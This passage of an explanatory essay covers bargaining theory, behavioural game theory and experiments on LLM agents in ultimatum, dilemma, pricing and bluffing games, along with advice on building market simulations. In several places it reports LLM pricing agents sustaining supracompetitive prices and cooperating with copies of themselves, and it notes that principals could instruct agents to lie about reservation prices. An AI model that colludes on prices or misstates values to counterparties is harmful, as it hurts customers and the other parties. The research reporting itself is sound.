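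Rounding can then remove the single answer. Binmore and colleagues show that if the sides can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both discount factors exceed 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. For an $80 surplus divided in whole dollars, the threshold is 0.9875, and discount factors for weekly offers at ordinary interest rates exceed it. The form of the delay cost can matter just as much. If each round costs the buyer a flat $1 and the seller a flat $2, a buyer who proposes first gets the entire $80. If the fees are swapped, the buyer gets $1. I would not expect any real agents to split a surplus that way, but a forecaster who models a per-message fee with Rubinstein's theory will predict these splits.

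### When neither side knows the other's limit

So far, each side has known the other's reservation price. When these prices are private, a buyer has a reason to understate its value and a seller to overstate its cost. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows how much money a mediator would need to remove those incentives. The mediator asks both sides for their reservation prices and orders a sale whenever the buyer's is higher. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value, so neither side can improve its own price by lying. For the grinder, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $120, so the mediator has to supply the other $80. Entry fees could raise some of the money, but fees high enough to cover the whole deficit would drive away the traders who expect to gain least.

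Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two sides can't be sure a worthwhile deal exists, no procedure with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy will complete every worthwhile trade. The theorem covers haggling of any length as well as single offers. It assumes that the two reservation prices are statistically independent and that neither side minds risk. It doesn't apply when both sides know that a gain exists. For example, if the seller's cost is never above $60 and the buyer's value is never below $80, a fixed price of $70 lets every trade go through.

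Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) analyses a procedure in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. Let the buyer's value b and the seller's cost s each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in units of $100. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12.

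We can check the buyer's rule. The seller's request is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises its offer p slightly, it wins a few more trades, each worth b − p. But it also pays half of the increase on every trade it was already winning, and the number of those trades is proportional to p − 1/4. The gain and loss balance when b − p = (p − 1/4)/2, which gives p = 2b/3 + 1/12.

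The two offers meet only if b − s is at least 1/4. A seller with a cost of $30 asks for $45. A buyer with a value of $70 offers $55, and they trade at $50. A buyer with a value of $50 offers only $41.67, so a $20 gain is lost. Across all possible pairs, completing every worthwhile trade would produce an average gain of 1/6. A gap of size g has probability density 1 − g, so the equilibrium secures

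∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or about 84% of the possible gain. No other procedure does better on average with these values. The share of deals looks much worse: 44% of worthwhile trades fail, although they are the ones with the smallest gains. A forecaster should therefore keep the deal rate separate from the share of surplus realised.

The same sealed-offer game has other equilibria. If every trader willing to deal at $50 names that price and everyone else makes an offer that is sure to fail, nobody gains by deviating, and the traders secure 75% of the possible gain. The 84% equilibrium also requires the traders to stop after one exchange, even when they missed a good deal. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in 7 cases out of 32, the traders can tell from the offers that both could gain from a trade, but the rules forbid it. A platform could enforce this by ending the negotiation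 after one exchange, but two agents that can keep talking would have reason to try again.

### Screening, signalling and delay

When talks continue after a refusal, the shop can learn about the buyer's value from that refusal. Suppose the shop's cost is again $40, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be $120 or $60. Only the shop makes offers, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. In the solution that Ausubel and colleagues give for two buyer types, the shop asks for $71.40, then $66, then $60 if the buyer keeps refusing.

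A $120 buyer gains $48.60 by accepting the first price. Waiting one round for $66 is worth the same (0.9 × $54), as is waiting two rounds for $60 (0.81 × $60). Two-thirds of these buyers accept the first price and the rest accept the second, while $60 buyers hold out for the third. Economists call this screening, because the uninformed side makes offers that different types of opponent answer differently. Delay is rational for the $60 buyer because it would lose money at the early prices, and refusing them convinces the seller that its value is low.

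The seller expects to earn $22.47 from this sequence, compared with $20 from asking for $60 immediately. It would expect $40 if it could commit to a price of $120, but after a refusal it would want to lower the price. A principal could write the commitment into its agent's instructions, though this would help only if the buyer's agent believed it. As the time between rounds shrinks, the seller expects to earn less, the opening price falls towards $60 and the sides agree almost immediately. This result is called the Coase conjecture, after the economist Ronald Coase, and it suggests that fast agents should lose little time to screening.

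In signalling, the informed side reveals its type by giving something up. Anat Admati and Motty Perry studied alternating offers in which a player can choose how long to wait before replying. In the grinder example, the seller opens at $82.11 if it thinks a high value is likely enough. A $120 buyer accepts, while a $60 buyer stays silent for about six rounds and then offers $49.47, which the seller accepts. The silence is just long enough that a $120 buyer gains nothing by copying it. This works only if the buyer cannot receive offers while silent. Otherwise, both sides would settle as soon as the silence revealed a low value, and high-value buyers would then copy the signal.

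Private information also weakens the prediction about patience. An earlier paper also called *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* notes that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole found cases in a two-period model where a player benefits from having more to lose from delay.

### Several equilibria and a computable benchmark

The usual solution for such games is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each player's strategy is the best available given its beliefs about the others, and players update those beliefs where possible by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. But Bayes' rule can't be applied after an offer that no type of buyer would make in the equilibrium, so the forecaster can assign the seller almost any belief. If the seller would treat every unexpected offer as proof that the buyer's value is high, buyers will avoid unexpected offers, and many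 patterns of expected offers can be equilibria. Ausubel and colleagues add that unlimited rounds also lead to multiple equilibria, because they allow strategies that depend on the history of the talks, as in the repeated pricing game.

Extra assumptions about beliefs can restore a single forecast. In *Bargaining Model Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), one side doesn't know how patient the other is. An AI agent's owner may face the same uncertainty if they can't see the rival agent's prompt. If those assumptions are used to restrict the equilibria, one outcome typically remains, and it depends on the uninformed side's initial belief.

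*Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (Feng and co-authors, 2015) applies the same approach to supply contracts. A buyer and a seller alternate offers over the quantity and the total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Liang and Xu turned the model into a program that computes a benchmark for LLM agents. In their version, each unit costs the seller $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. High demand averages 80 units and low demand averages 40, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The efficient order equals average demand in each case, and it creates a surplus of about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low.

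A high-type buyer may want to pose as a low type to get a smaller bill. Suppose the buyer makes the first offer and has a discount factor of 0.4, against the seller's 0.9. If the low type offered the efficient contract, it would pay about $2,011 for 40 units. A high type that copied this offer would earn $389, more than the $338 from its own contract. The low type therefore signals its type by ordering only about 38.3 units for $1,959, an offer the high type gains nothing by copying. If the buyer's discount factor is above about 0.55, the high type's own contract is attractive enough that neither type has to distort its order.

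The benchmark also predicts how many rounds a deal takes. When the buyer opens, both types settle in the first round. When the seller opens, the high type accepts, while the low type refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. The average over Liang and Xu's design is 1.25 rounds. Feng and co-authors derived the equilibrium only for negotiations that the seller opens. Liang and Xu added the case where the buyer opens and showed that their solution is an equilibrium, but did not claim that it is the only one. Agents that take three rounds therefore depart from this benchmark but may still be playing another equilibrium.

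### What the models leave out

Rubinstein's game has no last round, and a deadline can change the division considerably. Suppose the buyer and seller have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, and both know that talks end after ten rounds. If the buyer opens, the seller makes the last offer and could claim the whole surplus in that round, though people often refuse such offers. Working backwards from that offer gives the buyer 58%, compared with 71% without a deadline. With nine rounds, the buyer makes the last offer and gets 79%. Liang and Xu told their agents about a ten-round limit but calculated the benchmark shares from the unlimited game. With both discount factors at 0.9 and no private information, the limit would reduce an opening buyer's share from 53% to 34%, so the benchmark may not predict the division well in that case. An unknown deadline is easier to handle if it amounts to a constant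 chance p that talks break down after each refusal, because 1 − p then serves as the discount factor. If only one side knows the deadline, it is another piece of private information, and the prediction of immediate agreement is also in doubt.

When agents negotiate in free language, it is harder to say what game they are playing. Bergemann and colleagues note that a price mentioned in conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. The first-proposer advantage means little if nobody can tell which message was the first proposal. Conversation can also reveal reservation prices before any formal offer, which would upset the sealed-offer equilibrium and its 1/4 cutoff. The main protocols for connecting agents don't resolve these problems. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that these protocols specify how messages travel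 but don't guarantee that the resulting bargain is efficient or acceptable to both sides.

Most of the calculations above also concern a single price. Nash's formula can handle many issues, and in his example two people barter nine objects without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. The ball goes to Jack even though Bill values it more, because Bill has no better way to compensate him. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. If the units were dollars and they could also exchange money, Bill would keep the ball and each would gain 9. To calculate this, the forecaster needs both sides' values for every object. Agents that know their principals' tastes only roughly may agree on the wrong package, so the forecast of an efficient deal may be wrong even if they split the apparent gain as the formula predicts.

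The most basic assumption is that each agent knows its own reservation price and respects it. An agent that misreads its reservation price can agree to a deal outside the bargaining zone, as some language models have done in tests, and a forecast of how the sides divide the surplus then includes a gain that one of them never receives. Such errors can also push the number of deals above the theoretical prediction, so a high deal rate is not by itself a sign of good bargaining. Honesty could also raise the number of deals above the prediction. The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit applies to parties that misstate their values whenever doing so benefits them, and two agents that disclosed their true reservation prices and split the difference would complete every worthwhile trade. But either principal could then gain by instructing its agent to lie.

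## Where people and language models depart from equilibrium

When a negotiation has a known last round, the side that makes the final offer can in theory claim the whole gain. The ultimatum game tests that prediction. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so in equilibrium the proposer offers almost nothing and the responder accepts.

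People have departed from equilibrium in the ultimatum game since Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first ran it in 1982, as Albayaydh and Zhao note. Affonso (2026) collects human benchmarks in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which put the average offer across 37 studies at 40% of the sum. Teo (2026) reports in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that responders often reject offers below roughly 30%.

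When people depart from equilibrium, behavioural economists keep the same game but change their assumptions about what the players want or how well they reason. LLM agents learn from human writing, so the same changes might improve forecasts of their behaviour too.

### Envy and guilt

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes, a preference known as inequity aversion. If a player receives x and the other receives y, the player's satisfaction is

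U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The envy parameter α measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and the guilt parameter β measures how much they dislike having more. If the sum is 1 and the responder is offered a share s below half, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to them and rejecting is worth 0, so they accept only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α). *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α, which put the lowest acceptable offer between 27% and 33% of the sum.

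With α = 1, the customer who values a coffee grinder at $120 and knows that it costs the shop $40 would refuse any final price above $93.33, even though paying $110 would still leave a gain of $10. If the customer doesn't know the shop's cost, the forecaster also has to model what the customer believes about it.

In this model, a proposer gives away more than necessary only if the guilt value β exceeds 0.5, and typical values are only 0.2 to 0.3. Uncertainty about the responder has a stronger effect. Suppose four responders in five have α = 0.6, while the fifth has α = 4 and rejects anything below 44%. A proposer with β = 0.25 does better by offering everyone 44% than by offering 27% and losing one deal in five. An average offer of 40% may therefore come largely from fear of rejection, and a proposer who knew the responder would accept anything might offer far less.

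### Levels of reasoning

In 1995, Rosemarie Nagel studied how far ahead people think using a guessing game in which fairness plays no obvious part. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Whatever positive average the players expect, they should guess lower, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Nagel's participants guessed about 37 on average in the first round, so a guess of 24 would have beaten the equilibrium guess of 0.

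Level-k reasoning explains this by limiting the number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. The guess at level k is

50 × (2/3)^k,

or 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players instead believe that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) sets out the usual version, in which the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

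f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. With τ = 1, levels 0 and 1 are equally common. A level-2 player therefore expects an average of (50 + 33.3)/2 = 41.7 and guesses 27.8. Averaging over all levels gives a forecast of 37.8, close to Nagel's result. I picked τ with that result in view, so a fair test would be to use the same τ for another game.

The level-0 guess matters as much as the number of steps. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, studied the messages that human teammates sent each other before choosing. In the guessing game, players' beliefs about level-0 opponents matched how level-0 players behaved. In a variant of the 11–20 money-request game, another standard test, beliefs and behaviour differed, and neither fitted the usual assumption about level-0 players.

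Correcting for limited reasoning can raise or lower a price forecast, depending on what a level-0 seller is assumed to charge, and the theory doesn't specify that price. In the two-seller logit game, the competitive benchmark is the one-shot equilibrium price of 1.473. If a level-0 seller charges the joint-monopoly price of 1.925, the best responses are 1.662 at level 1, 1.555 at level 2 and 1.508 at level 3. Sellers who reason only a step or two would therefore charge supracompetitive prices without any threat of punishment. But if a level-0 seller charges its cost of 1.00, a level-1 seller charges 1.318, which is below the benchmark.

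### The centipede game and repeated dilemmas

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing sum of money, which ends the game, or pass. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, ran two six-step versions, one with 164 people and the other with 162. If nobody took the larger part, both players got nothing in the first version and half the money each in the second. In both versions, a selfish player who reasons backwards from the last step should take the larger part at the first opportunity.

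Games with the zero ending most often stopped at the second or third step, while those with the fair ending tended to stop at the beginning or the end. The chance that a player took the money rose by about 12 percentage points a step with the zero ending but stayed near 20% at every step with the fair ending. When participants played the fair-ending version again, the share of games that stopped at the first step fell from 30% to 15%, so experience moved them away from equilibrium.

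The equilibrium forecast was for no difference between the two versions, so it was wrong about direction as well as level. Saponara and colleagues reproduced both patterns by adding noise to the players' choices and a concern for the other player's payoff. They had to set the weight on the other's payoff to 0.1 in the zero-ending version and 0.4 in the fair-ending one. The weight presumably depended on the game's ending and not only on how generous the participants were by nature. A forecaster who applied the first version's weight to the second would have expected too little passing.

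The one-week grinder game is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging $100 and defecting means charging $80. If the players know that they will play ten rounds, backward induction predicts defection in all ten. According to Affonso's benchmarks, people cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once. In repeated games with a known end, cooperation declines and is typically between 10% and 20% in the last round. Small doubts about the other player can explain cooperation in early rounds, as Fudenberg and Maskin's result allows, but not in the last round, when a selfish player has no future cooperation to protect.

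Public goods games extend the dilemma to a group. In a ten-round version by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, four players each received 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributing a token left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off, though the group received 1.6 tokens in total. People typically start by contributing around half of their tokens and then cut back. Contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round in the data that Teo (2026) uses in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*.

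### Noisy choice

Quantal response models assume that players choose better actions more often, but not always. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, give the standard formula. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) / Σ exp(λ × U(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff and the sum runs over all available actions. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ rises the player almost always picks the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs also account for the other players' mistakes.

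For the grinder shops, measure weekly profit in thousands of dollars and let r be the probability that a shop charges $100. Charging $100 earns 0.9 + 2.1r on average, and charging $80 earns 2.4 + 1.6r. With λ = 1, the formula becomes

r = 1/(1 + exp(1.5 − 0.5r)),

which gives r = 0.20. Each shop charges $100 about one week in five, and the average price is about $84 instead of $80. Neither shop is colluding or punishing the other. With λ = 3, the probability falls to about 1%.

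λ depends on the units used for payoffs. If we measured the same profits in single dollars, λ would have to be 0.001 to give the same forecast. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore warn against comparing λ values across games with different payoff scales, or treating them as a measure of a player's rationality. For a language model, λ also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, so an owner could make an agent look less rational by raising the temperature. In a task where a model had to infer which box a ball came from, *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reports a fitted λ of 13.25 at a temperature of 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.0, with almost no randomness at 0.

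### Language models in the same games

Teo's *Divergent Minds* reviews 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare LLMs with people. The models were usually fairer than people in bargaining games, more cooperative in dilemmas and closer to equilibrium in guessing games. They did worse than people in a coordination game where the players had to settle on one of two equilibria. Teo could seldom extract the size of the difference, and many of the studies used models as old as GPT-3.5. The clearest figure comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

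Teo proposes that human play consists of a strategic response plus a behavioural correction, and that LLMs produce only the strategic response in well-known games because they have seen the solutions in their training data. The 65% figure is evidence against this, because defection is the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma and GPT-3.5 was further from it than people were.

Fairness corrections can fit LLM agents in the ultimatum game quite well. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), agents with profiles based on survey respondents offered 41% of the sum on average and often rejected low offers. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. But Albayaydh and Zhao report that LLMs stop rejecting low offers when told to act as pure maximisers. That instruction in effect sets the envy parameter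 to zero, so a forecaster can't use the human estimate of that parameter without knowing what the principal wrote in the prompt.

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) estimated the depth of reasoning of four open models from their play in all 144 two-player games in which each player has two actions and strictly ranks the four outcomes. Three of the models behaved roughly like level-1 players, as did the people who had played the same games. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, reasons at length before it answers, and its fitted level was 2.07. In games with two equilibria, GPT-OSS coordinated in 44% to 56% of pairings, similar to people's 47% to 53%, while the other three models coordinated in 17% to 33%. The poor coordination in Teo's review may therefore be partly specific to models that answer without reasoning first.

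Teo's second paper, on static level-k players, tested one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, guesses generally fell as the models grew, as they would if larger models reasoned more deeply. The exceptions were the 3-billion model in one compressed form, which guessed about 1, and the largest model, which guessed 44.4 at every temperature. That is further from equilibrium than the human average. But 44.4 is also 100 × (2/3)², which a player reaches in two steps by starting from the highest allowed number instead of from 50, so the guess alone doesn't show how deeply the model reasoned.

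In the public goods game, the models' average contributions rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size, while people's fell by 0.91. When Teo told the largest model what the others were contributing on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Among people, this partial matching tends to lower the average over time. The model partly matched others when asked directly, but it didn't respond that way to their contributions in earlier rounds.

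The same model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when the end was known. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning suited to the type of game and use it throughout. But these were small models, and the larger ones Affonso tested often behaved differently in the last round.

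Teo's results also show less variation among copies of one model than among people. People's guesses vary because some players reason further than others, but copies of one model cluster around one or two numbers. Raising the temperature widens the clusters without creating other types of player. On Teo's measure of spread in the public goods game, a single configuration scored 0.109, a mixture of configurations scored 0.179, and people scored 0.200. If all the shops in a market use the same model, their behavior may therefore vary less than a human experiment would suggest.

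### Cooperation and the length of the game

Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the prompt gave the number of rounds. The models were fairly similar in strategic depth and in competitive games such as auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Different opponents may account for part of this gap. The larger models played only scripted opponents, usually once per game and opponent, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. Still, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to at least 57% among the 16 models that all played one another.

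The models also differed in how they treated the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 began at almost 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, far above the human range. Its decline may have little to do with the approaching end, because it cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated but less than 5% after a defection, and some of the scripted opponents always defected.

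Yao and colleagues followed the process in a Cournot game, where firms choose quantities instead of prices. If the two firms produce x₁ and x₂, firm 1 earns 15x₁ − x₁(x₁ + x₂). In the one-shot equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25, but if both produce 3.75, each earns 28.1. Agents based on Gemini Pro, given a multi-round goal and told that the game was not zero-sum, started at 5. Agent 1 cut its output to 4 in round two, agent 2 followed, and both reached 3.75 by round five. When the researchers raised the output of one agent's rival to 5.625, the agent retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 after the rival cut back.

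Yao and colleagues described this behaviour by adding a weight θ on the other firm's profit, much like the concern for others in the human models. An agent that produces 4 against a rival's 5 is acting as if θ = 0.4. The weight rose from 0 to 1 as the agents began to cooperate, fell to 0 after the forced betrayal and fell again near the end. In the final round, one agent made its exact best response. The agents acted more like players who cooperate because they expect something in return than like players with a fixed taste for fairness, which would not disappear when the game was about to end. A fixed θ would therefore have forecast the last rounds poorly.

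In the same experiments, groups of more than two agents behaved erratically when they could see only the total output. Neither selfishness nor fairness explains this departure well. The total was enough for each agent to calculate the price and its own profit, so a rational player in the one-round game would not need to know the others' individual outputs.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) varied the conditions more systematically. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Attacking first gave the attacker its best outcome, but mutual restraint was better than mutual attack. Across four models and 80 games per condition, 65% of games ended in an attack when the agents didn't know how long the game would last. That share rose to 81% with three agents and to 100% when the agents knew the game would end after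 ten periods. It fell to 42.5% when two agents could exchange messages.

Theory predicts that a known end makes cooperation harder, and the agents in Chupilkin's game did cooperate less when the end was known. Backward induction predicts an attack in the first period, but the finite games had 1.7 peaceful periods on average before the attack. Every game with a known end finished in an attack, although one of the four models was Anthropic's Sonnet, from the same family as models that often cooperated in Affonso's last rounds. The two games have similar payoff rankings, but Affonso labelled the actions with neutral letters, and a single attack in Chupilkin's game removed any chance to retaliate later. A cooperation rate from one laboratory game is therefore a weak basis for forecasting behaviour in another.

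### Dependence on price history

Repeated dilemmas can have many equilibria, so agents that cooperate may simply be playing one that the forecaster didn't choose. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, used a game without this difficulty. Fifty GPT-5 agents decided whether to join an activity that became more valuable as more of the others joined. Agent i gains

θᵢ + βN − p,

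where θᵢ is its private value, N is the number of other participants, β is the strength of the network effect and p is the price.

A six-player example with private values from 1 to 6, β = 0.5 and p = 4.4 shows how to solve it. Players 5 and 6 join whatever the others do. Player 4 then gains 4 + 1 − 4.4 = 0.6 by joining, and player 3 gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1. Player 2 would lose 0.4, so four players join. The same steps give a single answer for 50 agents at the values of β that Liu and colleagues used, and past prices don't affect that answer.

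Without any history, the agents' predictions of how many of the 50 participants would join were typically off by 6.7 when the network effect was weak (β = 0.25) and by 14.0 when it was strong (β = 0.75). They predicted too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. The next table shows the typical error once the agents could see earlier rounds.

| Price path | Weak effect, last round only | Weak effect, longest history | Strong effect, last round only | Strong effect, longest history |
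|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steadily rising** | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| **Steadily falling** | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| **Swings that narrow** | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| **Swings that widen** | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

A long, steady history brought the agents much closer to equilibrium, but with irregular prices and a short memory they did worse than with no history. This suggests that they extended past patterns instead of solving the game. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a repeated public goods game whose equilibrium also doesn't depend on history. A forecaster could therefore expect equilibrium predictions to be more accurate in a market with steady trends than in one that has just had a shock, even if the agents and incentives are the same.

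### Whether better reasoning leads to equilibrium

This evidence may mean that departures from equilibrium are mistakes that will shrink as models reason better. In Ferraz and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS reasoned roughly one level deeper than the other models. Kitadai and colleagues, cited in Teo's review, found that play in the ultimatum game moved towards the theoretical solution as the agents' reasoning improved. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), some leading models showed deeper strategic behaviour than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors. For these models, a correction based on human level-k estimates would make the forecast worse.

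Familiarity with the games could inflate such results. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that the solutions to named games appear thousands of times in training data. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore altered the payoffs of three standard games and built a new one. When told how many steps the opponent reasoned, three of the four models chose the correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, even though the tests required up to ten steps. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right about half the time, mostly because it stopped one step short.

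The models did much worse in most games when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past actions. Even with the clearest histories, accuracy fell to 10% to 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game, though it was still 80% to 91% in the modified 11–20 game. The models could calculate a best response over many steps but struggled to predict what the opponent would do, and equilibrium requires players to do both. Shops' agents face the same problem when they observe only each other's prices.

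Better reasoning also doesn't necessarily lead to the one-shot equilibrium, since a more capable agent may be better at sustaining high prices in a repeated game. Ferraz and colleagues also cite work by Meulemans and co-authors on agents that cooperate with similar agents even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. When such an agent considers cooperating, it predicts that its counterpart, which reasons in the same way, will cooperate too. This calculation is deliberate, but it contradicts the usual assumption that a player can't infer anything about the other's choice from its own. That assumption is least likely to hold when both shops use the same model.

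The other reading is that the departures come from training and framing, in which case neither equilibrium nor human data is a reliable guide to how models will behave. Affonso's comparisons across model generations support this reading. Cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's fast models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If better reasoning simply led to defection, both companies' newer models should have become less cooperative. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline was not uniform even among OpenAI's models.

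Training a language model to follow instructions seems to affect its choices more when they are visibly about helping a group than when they are a comparison of four numbers. Ferraz and colleagues compared a Qwen model before and after this training, and the two versions chose almost identically in their one-shot games. In Teo's public goods game, the same kind of training raised first-round contributions, and no other setting had as large an effect on them.

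Each reading therefore fits some games better than others. In games like the guessing game, where more steps of reasoning lead to one answer, equilibrium forecasts should become more accurate as models improve, provided the agents can also predict one another. When the agents could all gain by cooperating, better reasoning doesn't determine what they will do, and their behavior depends more on the particular model and prompt. Most of this research tested models with only a scripted prompt, as van Duijn and colleagues note, without the tools and added reasoning steps a commercial agent might have.

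Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested seven models in a bluffing game where a player with a low private number could claim a higher one and risk a challenge. In the equilibrium they calculated, players with a low number bluff two-thirds of the time, but the models' rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A simpler forecast, each model's own average bluffing rate, predicted its later choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response forecast they tried. However, that average was reliable only when the wording of the game stayed the same. When they reframed the game, Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8% to at least 65%.

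## Building a simulation and reading its results

The models' past bluffing rates were a reliable guide only while the wording of the game stayed the same. A sandbox simulation's results also depend on its set-up, and the forecaster makes the most important choices before the first run.

### Fixing the question and the measure

For the grinder shops, the question might be whether the price will fall when a third shop opens, and the measure the average price customers pay over the next four Mondays. The forecaster should write both down before running the simulation. With a dozen independent measures and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a significant change by chance alone.

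A single measure can also hide one party's losses behind another's gains. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated hotel bookings to test two platform rules. One stops the seller's agent from asking about the buyer's budget, and the other stops it from forcing optional extras into the base price. They tried both rules on two scripted sellers, whose behaviour they knew in advance. Buyers gained 44.0 units in each case. The seller that maximised profit lost 68.5, so total value fell by 24.5. The seller that bundled unwanted extras lost only 25.3, so total value rose by 18.7. Anyone who measured only the buyers' gain would have thought the rules worked equally well in both markets.

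### Writing the market rules

Bergemann and colleagues give each agent a fixed set of commands, so that it's clear which prices in a conversation are binding. One command makes a binding offer, another accepts or rejects the other side's offer, and a third sends a non-binding message. Agents can also look up past prices, wait or quit. Each negotiation lasts at most ten rounds, with up to three commands per turn. A program can then calculate who gained what in all 15,000 negotiations without anyone reading the conversations. But such a simulation can't show misunderstandings about whether a deal exists, which agents that negotiate by email might well have.

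The length of a run also affects what the forecast describes. In the pricing experiment of Fish and colleagues, each run has 300 periods, and the main results are averages over the last 50. If the agents set prices once a week, the run would cover almost six years and the results would describe roughly the final year. A consumer group asking about next month would need results from the first four periods, when the agents are still experimenting. *Market-Bench* (2026), a trading simulation with 20 agents, has only six steps, which leaves little time for sellers to punish price cuts and then forgive them. Chupilkin found that agents also behave differently when they know which round is the last, and Fish and colleagues don't mention an end in their prompt.

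### Choosing models, memory and information

Besides running the shops' own model version, the forecaster should give the simulated agents the same information the shops give theirs. Fish and colleagues tell each agent its unit cost, both sellers' past prices, and its own past sales and profits, but withhold the demand formula. An agent that had the formula could calculate the competitive price of 1.473, so the experiment would partly test its algebra. Without the formula, the agent has to learn by trying prices, as most shops do. If a shop has a good estimate of demand and shares it with its agent, the simulated agent should have it too.

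Language models keep no memory from one call to the next, so the designer has to supply it. Fish and colleagues show the agent the last 100 periods and two files, one for plans and one for insights, which it rewrites each period. In tests with a single seller, the agent found the best price in all 12 runs when it had both files, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased both after every period. Erasing just one file made little difference. If a forecaster leaves out memory that a commercial agent has, they may therefore mistake the effects of forgetting for a pricing strategy.

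### Benchmarks and sanity checks

A forecaster can't tell much from an average price of 1.70 without calculating the competitive and joint-monopoly prices for the same rules. Data on people, where they exist, provide another comparison. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) uses the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, and finds that markets of LLM agents approach the competitive equilibrium less closely than markets of people do. Comparing the agents only with the theoretical equilibrium would have shown how far they were from it, but not that people get closer.

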